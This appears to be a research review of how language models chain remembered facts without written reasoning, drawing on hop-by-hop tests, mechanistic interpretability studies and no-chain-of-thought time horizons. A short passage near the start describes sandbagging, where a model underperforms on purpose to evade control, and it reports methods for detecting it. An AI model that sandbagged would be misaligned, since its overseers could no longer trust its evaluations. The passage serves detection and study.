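A more thorough check is to train the model to answer directly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes an early example from the work that introduced GSM8K. A model with 6 billion parameters got 5.2% right when trained to give only final answers, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its steps. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore cannot explain the whole gap for that model. But this training can also teach the model new ways to solve problems, and then the result no longer describes the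 original model.

Errors in the answer key also lower the score. Greenblatt checked for them by letting Opus 4.5 reason before it answered. Its answers matched the key on 90.6% of his problems, and on 97.6% of the easier ones, so most of the answers in the key must be right.

Finally, a model may do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could sometimes do this when prompted to. As of January 2026, there was no evidence that any did so spontaneously. AISI has also evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that underperform and another tries to identify them.

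Sandbagging is especially hard to detect in a no-CoT test because there is no written reasoning that might reveal it. Researchers can check for it by briefly training the model on correct immediate answers. If the model's score jumps after a few examples, even on unrelated kinds of problem, it probably had the ability already. A small change could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the training failed to overcome the sandbagging.

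## Answering questions that chain two or three remembered facts

A model that answers "radon" to the question about Tesla's age at death may have looked up two facts in a row or taken a shortcut. Most research on chained facts since 2024 has tried to distinguish the two. Some early results suggested that models could hardly chain facts without writing out the steps, but by late 2026 one model could answer questions that seem to need four or five steps.

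### Testing each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of each hop inside three LLaMA-2 models from Meta. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the bridge entity is the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

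To test the first hop, they replaced the song with one by another singer, such as "Thriller". At the end of the description, they converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, which a model normally does only after its last layer. They checked whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" scored higher with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". If the model ignored the description, this would happen half the time. They also tested changing the relation instead of the song, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

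To test the second hop, they altered the residual stream slightly so that it represented Stevie Wonder more strongly. If the model uses the singer's identity to find his mother, this change should move its predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50%. The table shows how often each test succeeded at its best layer.

| Model size (parameters) | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
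|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The largest model was better than the smaller ones at identifying the singer, but no better at using that to find his mother. Yang and colleagues thought this might point to a basic limitation of transformers or of the way they learn from text. The result also fits an earlier finding by Press and colleagues that, as models get larger, they improve faster on single questions than on questions that combine them.

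The results depended heavily on the type of question. In the smallest model, both hops succeeded for at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64%, the rate expected if each hop succeeds 80% of the time.

These tests count how often a score moves in the right direction, however slightly, so they do not measure how often a model answers correctly. Each test also covers only one layer at a time, so it could miss reasoning spread over several. Yang and colleagues therefore say their figures may understate what the models can do.

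### Removing questions with shortcuts

Counting correct answers is more direct, but it only works if the questions have no shortcuts. Later in 2024, Yang and several co-authors built a dataset called SOCRATES for this purpose. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. Johansson is American, and many documents mention her together with the United States, so a model could give the right answer from that association without using her year of birth.

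SOCRATES therefore leaves out questions whose first and last entities appear together in training text. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched large public text collections instead. If no document mentions both the person and the host country, a model that answers correctly has probably used the year as an intermediate step. The researchers also removed questions that models could guess or answer from only part of the wording. For example, the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess whatever the year.

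The search cannot catch every shortcut, because a company's private data may include documents that the public collections lack, and two entities can be linked indirectly through several documents. Still, the search removes the most obvious shortcut, which earlier tests had mostly left in place.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, since the model may not know one of the facts. The researchers dealt with this by asking for each fact separately and counting only the questions for which the model knew both. Latent composability is the share of these questions that the model answers correctly without a chain of thought. Suppose a model knows both facts for 400 out of 500 questions and immediately answers 100 of those 400 correctly. Its latent composability is 25%. The other 100 questions do not count, even if the model gets some of them right.

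The best models answered about 80% of questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The measure includes only facts the model knows, so lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap.

The researchers found that the models formed a representation of the bridge entity more often on the types of question they answered well. This suggests that failures often start at the first hop, though it doesn't explain why years are harder. One possible reason is that people often refer to a country without naming it, as in "her home country", and then say something about it, but they rarely identify a year by who was born in it and then say what else happened that year.

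### Teaching models invented facts

Another way to exclude memorised answers is to make up the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) to teach models about fictional married couples and where each spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

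The researchers generated 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. These two-hop examples were meant to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of every question, this made 68,580 training examples.

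The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts and answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also check the probability that the two open-weight models gave the correct city, and it was no higher than for a city taken at random from the other test answers.

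Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the birthplace was stored in a lower layer than the marriage. They trained Llama's lower layers on the marriages and its higher layers on the birthplaces, but this did not help. Random placement would not explain the failure either, since about half of the pairs would be in the right order and the models should get about half of the questions right. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally also did not help, because its effect did not carry over to new couples.

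The same model did much better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt stated them. Success with a shared document is weak evidence that the model made two hops, because if Russ and Showing appear in the same text, the model can learn to connect them directly, without going through Hay.

The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. The model knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document connected him to Nadia.

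They did this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, covering subjects such as countries of birth and programming languages. The fine-tuned models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, they answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, clearly above chance. If nearly all of those correct answers came from questions whose second fact the models knew, their latent composability was about 20/65, or 31%.

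This is among the clearest evidence that a language model can chain two facts it learned separately, because no memorised link could produce the answers. The model tested was small by current standards.

### Why the authors dropped the word "curse"

The paper was first titled *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The later title omits this claim and mentions only lessons. The paper still reports that models fail to combine two invented facts, but they succeed when one of the facts is real, which rules out a general inability to combine separately learned facts.

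Balesni and colleagues now warn that testing a model with real facts can overestimate its ability, because it may have seen those facts combined before, and that testing it with invented facts can underestimate its ability, because brief fine-tuning differs from the training in which models normally learn about the world.

The researchers suggest that the failure occurs because the model has to use the bridge entity as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs Hay as an input to find Hay's birthplace. A representation suited to producing the name may be no use for looking up another fact. Writing the name down solves this because "Hay" is then part of the input. This explanation alone doesn't explain why one real fact is enough to make the chain work, and they left that question open.

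### Natural facts that have little to do with each other

Greenblatt went back to real facts, which models learn in the usual way, and relied on pairing unrelated ones to prevent shortcuts.

Most of his chains link facts through numbers. They usually start with a question whose answer is a whole number N, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. N then identifies the element with that atomic number, the Nth state to join the union, or the winner of an Oscar, a Nobel Prize or the Miss America title in the year 1900 + N. A further hop can lead from a state to its flower, motto or number of counties, or from a prize winner to their year or day of birth.

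A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is the atomic number of calcium. Calcium is element 20, the twentieth state was Mississippi, and its state flower is the magnolia. Knowing about calcium doesn't help a model guess the flower directly.

Greenblatt's 5% limit on how often the most common answer could be correct also applied to the intermediate results, so a model could not easily skip a hop by guessing. He also avoided phrases that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" refers to Andrew Johnson so often that a model may recognise him immediately, which would turn a two-hop question about his birthday into a one-hop question. He never used the same kind of lookup twice in a chain because the second could undo the first, as in "the element whose atomic number is that of oxygen", which is oxygen.

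Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the lookups right when tested on each one separately, and it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Nearly all of its failures without written reasoning therefore came from combining the facts rather than recalling them.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without chain of thought. For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, a count from 1 to 300 followed each question, which raised their scores. GPT-4's figures are for whichever prompt format gave it the highest score.

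| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 | at or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 | at or near chance |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 | at or near chance |

GPT-4 scored low enough on three-hop questions that it may have been guessing. Later models have not improved steadily, since Opus 4 scored higher than the newer Opus 4.5.

Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt prefilled its replies, capped them at 20 tokens, and counted an answer as wrong if the response contained any reasoning. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, and he put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports his low estimate, because even a short piece of hidden reasoning should have helped there.

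How well known the facts are also affects scores, but the effect differs by model. Using better-known facts raised Opus 4's two-hop score to 52% but lowered Gemini's from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that this is because Gemini is unusually good at recalling obscure prize winners, and the easier set had none.

He also used his tests to settle a prediction the researcher Leo Gao made in January 2023, that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao had proposed two questions to test this by 2026. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each got right in all 128 attempts. The other asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini got it right about 80% of the time with the count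 to 300 and 20% without it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. On a larger set of such element questions, Gemini scored 36%.

Gemini's results also show that numbers and years can work as bridges. The 5% result for years in SOCRATES therefore reflected the models at the time, or those particular questions, rather than a fixed limit on what a forward pass can do.

### Longer chains and newer models

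Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open-weight models on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. As in measurements of latent composability, they counted only chains in which the model knew every fact. On two-hop questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia scored between 37% and 64%. On questions with four or more hops, none of the three got more than 12% right. They did far better when the prompt stated the facts.

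Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that should be more than one hop apart. This check is weaker than the one in SOCRATES. Many web pages mention *Jaws*, Steven Spielberg and his birth in 1946 together, whether or not Wikidata links the film to the year, so models have probably memorised some of the two-hop answers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. In an informal test, one tester wrote 24 questions by hand and asked each at least 20 times, with no reasoning tokens in any reply. Every question in one series asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions describe Belgrade in increasingly indirect ways. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

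| How the question identifies the city | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Every question ends with the same three steps, so the fall in Astra's score comes from the longer description of the city. Memorised answers are unlikely because the tester had just made up many of the questions. But repeating a question 50 times measures how reliably the model answers that question, and gives little evidence of how it would do on others. Estimating Astra's limit reliably would require a larger set of questions with many different chains.

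Astra may also have skipped working out which capital lies furthest downstream, because the words "Danube", "airport" and "inventor" together could be enough to lead it to the right person. In any such test, a correct answer to a well-designed question is good evidence that the model combined facts internally, but the model may have used fewer lookups than the tester counted.

### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

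A model that knows two facts but cannot combine them may have too few layers to do one lookup after the other. In two studies from 2026, better training fixed such failures without adding layers, so those failures had a different cause.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used fine-tuning to change facts that models had already learned. For instance, a model might be trained to change a person's country of citizenship to Japan. It should then give Japan's head of state when asked for the head of state of that person's country. Shi tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 213 such questions each.

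The fine-tuned models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts and 86% to 91% of the second facts, but they answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. They had scored 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were the bridge entity itself, such as Japan when the correct answer was a person.

Shi found that ordinary fine-tuning had trained the models to output the new country but had hardly changed their representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of", which in most cases still resembled the old country more than the new one. Shi therefore added a second training objective that pulled this representation towards the model's representation of the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy on them rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the facts the models had learned originally.

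The improvement shows that these models had enough layers to look up the second fact. It doesn't show that they could also do the whole first lookup from scratch, because training used phrases much like those in the test questions and may have done part of that lookup in advance. Shi's explanation also concerns bridge entities the model already knows, such as Japan, not invented people like Hay.

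In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to that one. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. The model learned all the single facts but saw two-hop questions about only some of them.

After long training, the model could combine facts in new ways if the second fact had already served as the second hop in another question, even if the first fact had only appeared alone. When the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

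Zhang and colleagues trace this to which layers learn to retrieve facts. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer, and its upper layers only have to pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the first fact, so the upper layers have to retrieve the second, which they never learned to do. Training the upper layers on the same single facts, in the form those layers would receive them, greatly improved the results, again without any new two-hop questions. Sharing weights between the upper and lower layers also worked, since a fact learned in either set of layers was then available in both.

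This could explain the puzzle Balesni and colleagues left open. Their invented birthplaces had never been used as a second hop in training, and the models failed. In contrast, the creator of Scala appeared in the model's original training data, probably in many contexts, including some that referred to the language indirectly. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and an eight-layer model trained on symbols may not behave like Llama.

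Depth probably still matters for longer chains. If every handover of a result from one lookup to the next were equally likely to succeed, accuracy would fall by the same factor with each extra hop. Gemini scored 60% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, which need one handover, so it would score 0.6² = 36% on three hops and 0.6³ = 22% on four. It actually scored 34% on three hops but was at or near chance on four. Similarly, the best two-hop score that Detkov and colleagues report, 64%, would imply 26% on four hops, more than double what any of the three models achieved. Later handovers therefore seem to fail more often than earlier ones, as they would if the model were running out of layers. But the longer questions also use different facts, some of which may be harder to combine.

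## What happens inside the layers during a two-hop answer

If models fail on longer chains because they run out of layers, the second lookup should happen in later layers than the first, and it should fail when the first happens too late. Researchers can check this by reading the residual stream at each layer, or by changing it and observing how the answer changes.

### From a song to the singer's wife

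In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six open models process questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To limit shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer with part of the chain missing, for example when given only "The spouse of Imagine is".

Converting the residual stream into token scores works poorly in the lower layers, where an entity can be present in a form that wouldn't yet produce its name. Biran and colleagues therefore used Patchscopes. They copied the numbers at one position and layer and pasted them over the last word of a second prompt, a technique called activation patching. The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, beginning with "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continues the pattern by describing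 whatever the pasted numbers represent. If it describes John Lennon, the copied numbers already represented him.

When the models answered correctly, Lennon usually became readable in the lower layers, at the word "Imagine". Attention in the middle layers then carried information from that word to the last word of the question. To test this, the researchers blocked attention between the two positions in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Together, this test and two others showed signs of the transfer in 78% to 97% of correct answers. Yoko Ono then became readable at the last word, mostly in the middle and upper layers.

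The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly and for those it answered incorrectly despite having learned both facts.

| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge: correct / failed | Answer: correct / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
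| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge appears before the answer. In four of the six models, it appears later in failed questions than in correct ones, but in the other two it appears slightly earlier, so a late first hop can explain only some of the failures. In 33% to 65% of failed questions, the right answer was readable at the last word in some layer, although the model wrote something else. Some of these readings may be luck, because the method tries many combinations of layers and takes three samples from each.

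### Moving a late result back down

If the second lookup fails because it starts in too high a layer, starting it in a lower one should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded the residual stream at one position in a higher layer, ran the same question again, and pasted the recording into a lower layer at the same position. The pass then continued as usual, so the recorded state went through some of the layers a second time.

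For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and some could succeed by chance. The researchers say back-patching is not yet practical for answering questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

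Shi found more direct evidence that timing matters. In questions such as who the head of state of a person's country is, he replaced the model's representation of the phrase describing the country with its representation of the country's name, taken from a neutral sentence. Doing this in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. This was nearly as good as stating the country in the question, which gave 22–34%. Making the replacement in late layers did not help.

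When a model identifies the bridge entity in a late layer, the second lookup could fail for two reasons. There may be too few layers left to complete it, since even a single lookup goes through several stages in different layers, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026). Or there may be enough layers left, but they may not contain the second fact. Back-patching does not separate these reasons, because moving the state to an earlier layer gives it both more layers to pass through and access to whatever facts the lower layers hold.

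### From Dallas to Austin

These methods require a researcher to choose in advance which entity to look for. An attribution graph instead starts from the model's answer and traces which internal concepts contributed to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that shows how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

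A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute containing 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

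In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital city. Together, the two groups of features produce the answer "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The model therefore used a two-step route and a direct association at the same time, so a single answer can involve both reasoning and memory.

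The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The Texas step therefore affected the answer, and changing it was enough to outweigh the shortcut.

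This is one example, which the researchers chose because their method worked on it. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment does not show how often Claude takes two steps or how much the shortcut contributes on other questions.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model that processes images as well as text. The model was shown the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital, and it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". With the same flag and question, changing the model's internal representation of the country changed the answer to "Athens, Attica". In 40 such cases, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control.

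### Answers that appear before the bridge

In longer chains, the bridge entity doesn't always become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on two- to four-hop questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average (at the last word), while the first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6 (at the starting entity).

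A model that worked out each hop in turn could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many entities that fit the wording of the question, including likely answers, and that attention in higher layers then selects one. For example, a question that ends by asking for the capital of a country could lead the lower layers to recall several capitals before the model has identified the country. This early recall would hint at the answer, alongside any hop-by-hop work.

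One experiment tested whether the hint matters by disturbing the lower layers at different positions. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disturbing the last few words reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Llama 3 showed the clearest reversal, but its last words mattered much less than the starting entity, so the early answer was not the main influence on its output.

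The study selected questions for which the model knew every fact and got the final answer right, so it may have included some whose answers the model could guess from the wording. Early recall may be common on such questions and rarer on ones like Greenblatt's, where the facts are mostly unrelated. An entity can also become readable in a layer without the model using it there.

### Why the upper layers need their own copy of a fact

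Small models trained from scratch make it easier to study whether the upper layers are too few to finish the second hop or don't store the facts it needs. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions with answers, built from 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts.

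After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, but no more than 9% of new two-hop questions built from the same 95% of facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of the new questions correctly, a late change from memorising to generalising known as grokking. On questions built from the other 5% of facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

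Activation patching showed that the model at first mostly linked the start of a chain directly to the answer. After grokking, the layers up to the fifth retrieved the bridge entity, and the layers above used it to find the answer.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. Memorising everything takes about 314,000 items: the 40,000 facts plus an answer for every two-hop training question. Combining facts takes at most 80,000, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers for the first hop and another in the upper layers for the second. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the more compact solution. Grokking happened sooner with stronger weight decay, as the explanation predicts, and also with more two-hop questions per fact. Increasing the number of facts and questions together made no difference.

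This also explains the failure on the remaining 5%. Training encourages the model to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact serves as a second hop in the training data. Other facts are missing from those layers, so the second lookup fails. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why Yang and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second in Meta's models.

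A second task supports the explanation. The model learned the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to determine which of two entities had the higher value for a given attribute. The comparison also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other. The lower layers retrieved both facts in parallel and the upper layers compared them, so the model needed to store each fact only once. After grokking, the model could compare entities even when their facts had never appeared in a comparison during training.

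Zhang and colleagues used the same experimental design and found evidence that when a question needs only one fact, the upper layers just pass on the answer. For these questions, a linear formula could predict the final output almost perfectly from the fifth layer, but it was much less accurate for two-hop questions.

The version with shared weights helps show whether failures came from missing facts or too few layers. It still had eight layers, but the upper four reused the weights of the lower four, so facts stored in the lower layers were also available in the upper ones. On questions where neither fact had been part of a training chain, accuracy rose from near chance to 84%. In these small models, then, most of the failures occurred because the upper layers lacked a copy of the facts, and eight layers were enough for two hops.

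The benefit depends on the model. With a design like Meta's Llama, accuracy on the same kind of question was only 54%, and on real facts from Wikidata the two designs got 66% and 62%. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also found that sharing weights between repeated passes through four layers was enough for models to combine facts in new ways. However, *DiscoLoop* (2026) observes that ordinary looped transformers still fail to do this, even though the same facts are available in every loop. Even when the second lookup can reach the fact it needs, it may fail if the bridge entity arrives in a form it cannot use.

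### How data and layers grow with the number of hops

Wang and colleagues studied only two hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained 12-layer models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on questions with two, three and four hops. The facts were about 500 invented people, each linked to others through 20 relations, as in "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". One two-hop question is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training data contained every fact and some of the questions, and the models were tested on questions that were not in it.

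For two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy. With the same number, the models were close to guessing on longer chains. They needed 200,000 questions to reach 95% on three hops and 2 million to reach 100% on four. With 1 million four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, although three chain lengths are few points for fitting a curve.

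The number of possible questions grows even faster. With 20 relations and 100 people to start from, there are 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. The successful models were therefore trained on half of the two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop questions and an eighth of the four-hop questions, and had to infer the answers to the rest.

Longer chains are hard to learn because of the number of combinations, not the number of facts in each chain. With only one relation for each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Models that started with two hops before moving on to three and four also needed less data, 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

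Yao and colleagues studied a trained four-hop model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify something from a model's internal states. The probes could identify every bridge entity at the last token of the question. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they also replaced some internal states with those from questions where one entity had been changed. Changing the first bridge had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second had most of its effect in layers two and three, and later bridges mattered in higher layers. The model therefore looked up the entities in order, all at the last position, whereas Biran and colleagues usually found the bridge at the starting entity.

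If each hop uses its own layers, longer chains should need deeper models. In a smaller experiment, Yao and colleagues trained models with two to five layers on enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| Chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Three hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
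| Four hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The models needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two hops, four layers for three hops and five for four, which is one more layer per hop. Pointer doubling would need fewer layers for three or four hops. By the formula that Sanford and colleagues found for hops through a prompt, three layers are enough for two or three hops, and four layers are enough for four. The two patterns differ by at most one layer at these lengths, so the experiment is weak evidence about how depth grows on much longer chains.

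Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for linear growth. In their questions, the relations come before the name, so the model's processing of the relations can't depend on the name. At the name and the three tokens after it, the model can get information about the relations only through attention.

Suppose the model has L layers with H attention heads each, and each head delivers d numbers of p bits. The four final tokens can then receive at most 4LHdp bits. For some sets of relations, chains of k hops define at least 1.5^k different ways of getting from names to answers. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits, so

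L ≥ k / (8pdH).

For a model of fixed width, the minimum number of layers therefore grows in proportion to k. The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on the name in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, but they do not know whether the result holds without it.

Pointer doubling in a prompt breaks this assumption because each position attends to wherever its current note points. With remembered facts, the model would instead have to merge "teacher" and "instructor" into a single relation before it reaches the name, then merge pairs of merged relations, and so on. Each merged relation would need an entry for every person.

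In practice, the bound is far too weak to explain the table. With 12 heads and 768 numbers of 16 bits each, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. A lookup table for the 100 people at each step takes about 660 bits, and the residual stream at one position has room for more than 12,000, so width doesn't obviously prevent merging either. The models may have looked up one entity after another because that method is easier to learn, even if a shallower one exists.

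## Mathematics by direct answer, measured in human working time

A tester can count the hops in a chain of facts, but most problems have no agreed number of steps, because one correct solution may be much longer than another. Researchers instead measure such problems by how long humans take to solve them. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human working time at which its immediate answers are right half the time. In mathematics, it was about three to four minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Estimates for GPT-6 Astra in late 2026 range from about 15 to 40 minutes.

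### From right and wrong answers to a horizon

The method comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and released its first set of timed tasks in March 2025. METR lets models reason and use tools for as long as a task needs. A no-CoT horizon is calculated the same way, but from answers that models give immediately.

The tester needs problems of very different lengths and an estimate of how many minutes, t, each one takes a person. The model answers them all, and the tester fits a logistic curve to the results:

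p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

p(t) is the share of t-minute problems the model should get right, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply accuracy falls as problems get longer. A program finds the h and b that best fit the model's right and wrong answers. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p(t) is one half.

Suppose h is 4 minutes and b is 0.7. For a one-minute problem, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 is 2, so p = 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%. For a 16-minute problem, the difference is −2, and p is about 20%. With this value of b, the odds of a right answer roughly halve each time the human time doubles.

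| Human time | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min | 8 min | 16 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a right answer | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Expected accuracy | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. In this example the 80% horizon is one minute, a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b were 0.35, accuracy would fall more slowly as problems got longer, and the 80% horizon would be only 15 seconds, although the 50% horizon would still be 4 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in accuracy on short problems.

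On problems as long as its 50% horizon, a model seems to get roughly the same half right each time, rather than having an even chance on each problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that a model mostly gets the same problems right when the prompt changes, and Astra's answers hardly varied when its testers asked again.

AISI says its time horizons for hacking tasks apply only to tasks similar to those in its test suite. Likewise, a time horizon measured on school competition problems doesn't predict how a model would do on a topology proof that takes a mathematician equally long.

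The human times are often estimates too. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems

Greenblatt wanted each of his 907 competition problems to take one to ten minutes for a typical qualifier for the AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. He had Opus 4.5 estimate the times rather than timing students. The model reasoned about each problem, taking into account the concepts, the number of steps, the insight required and the amount of calculation.

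Opus 4.5 correctly answered about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes, so that is its approximate horizon on this set. Greenblatt repeated each question five times in the prompt, and the horizon would be a little shorter without the repeats.

He lists ten of these problems, and Opus 4.5 got six of them right. It solved one that asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, and failed to work out how many points the fifth-placed team in a football league had.

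Greenblatt also generated 3,000 arithmetic problems, which test calculation with no need to understand a question in words. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One example is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

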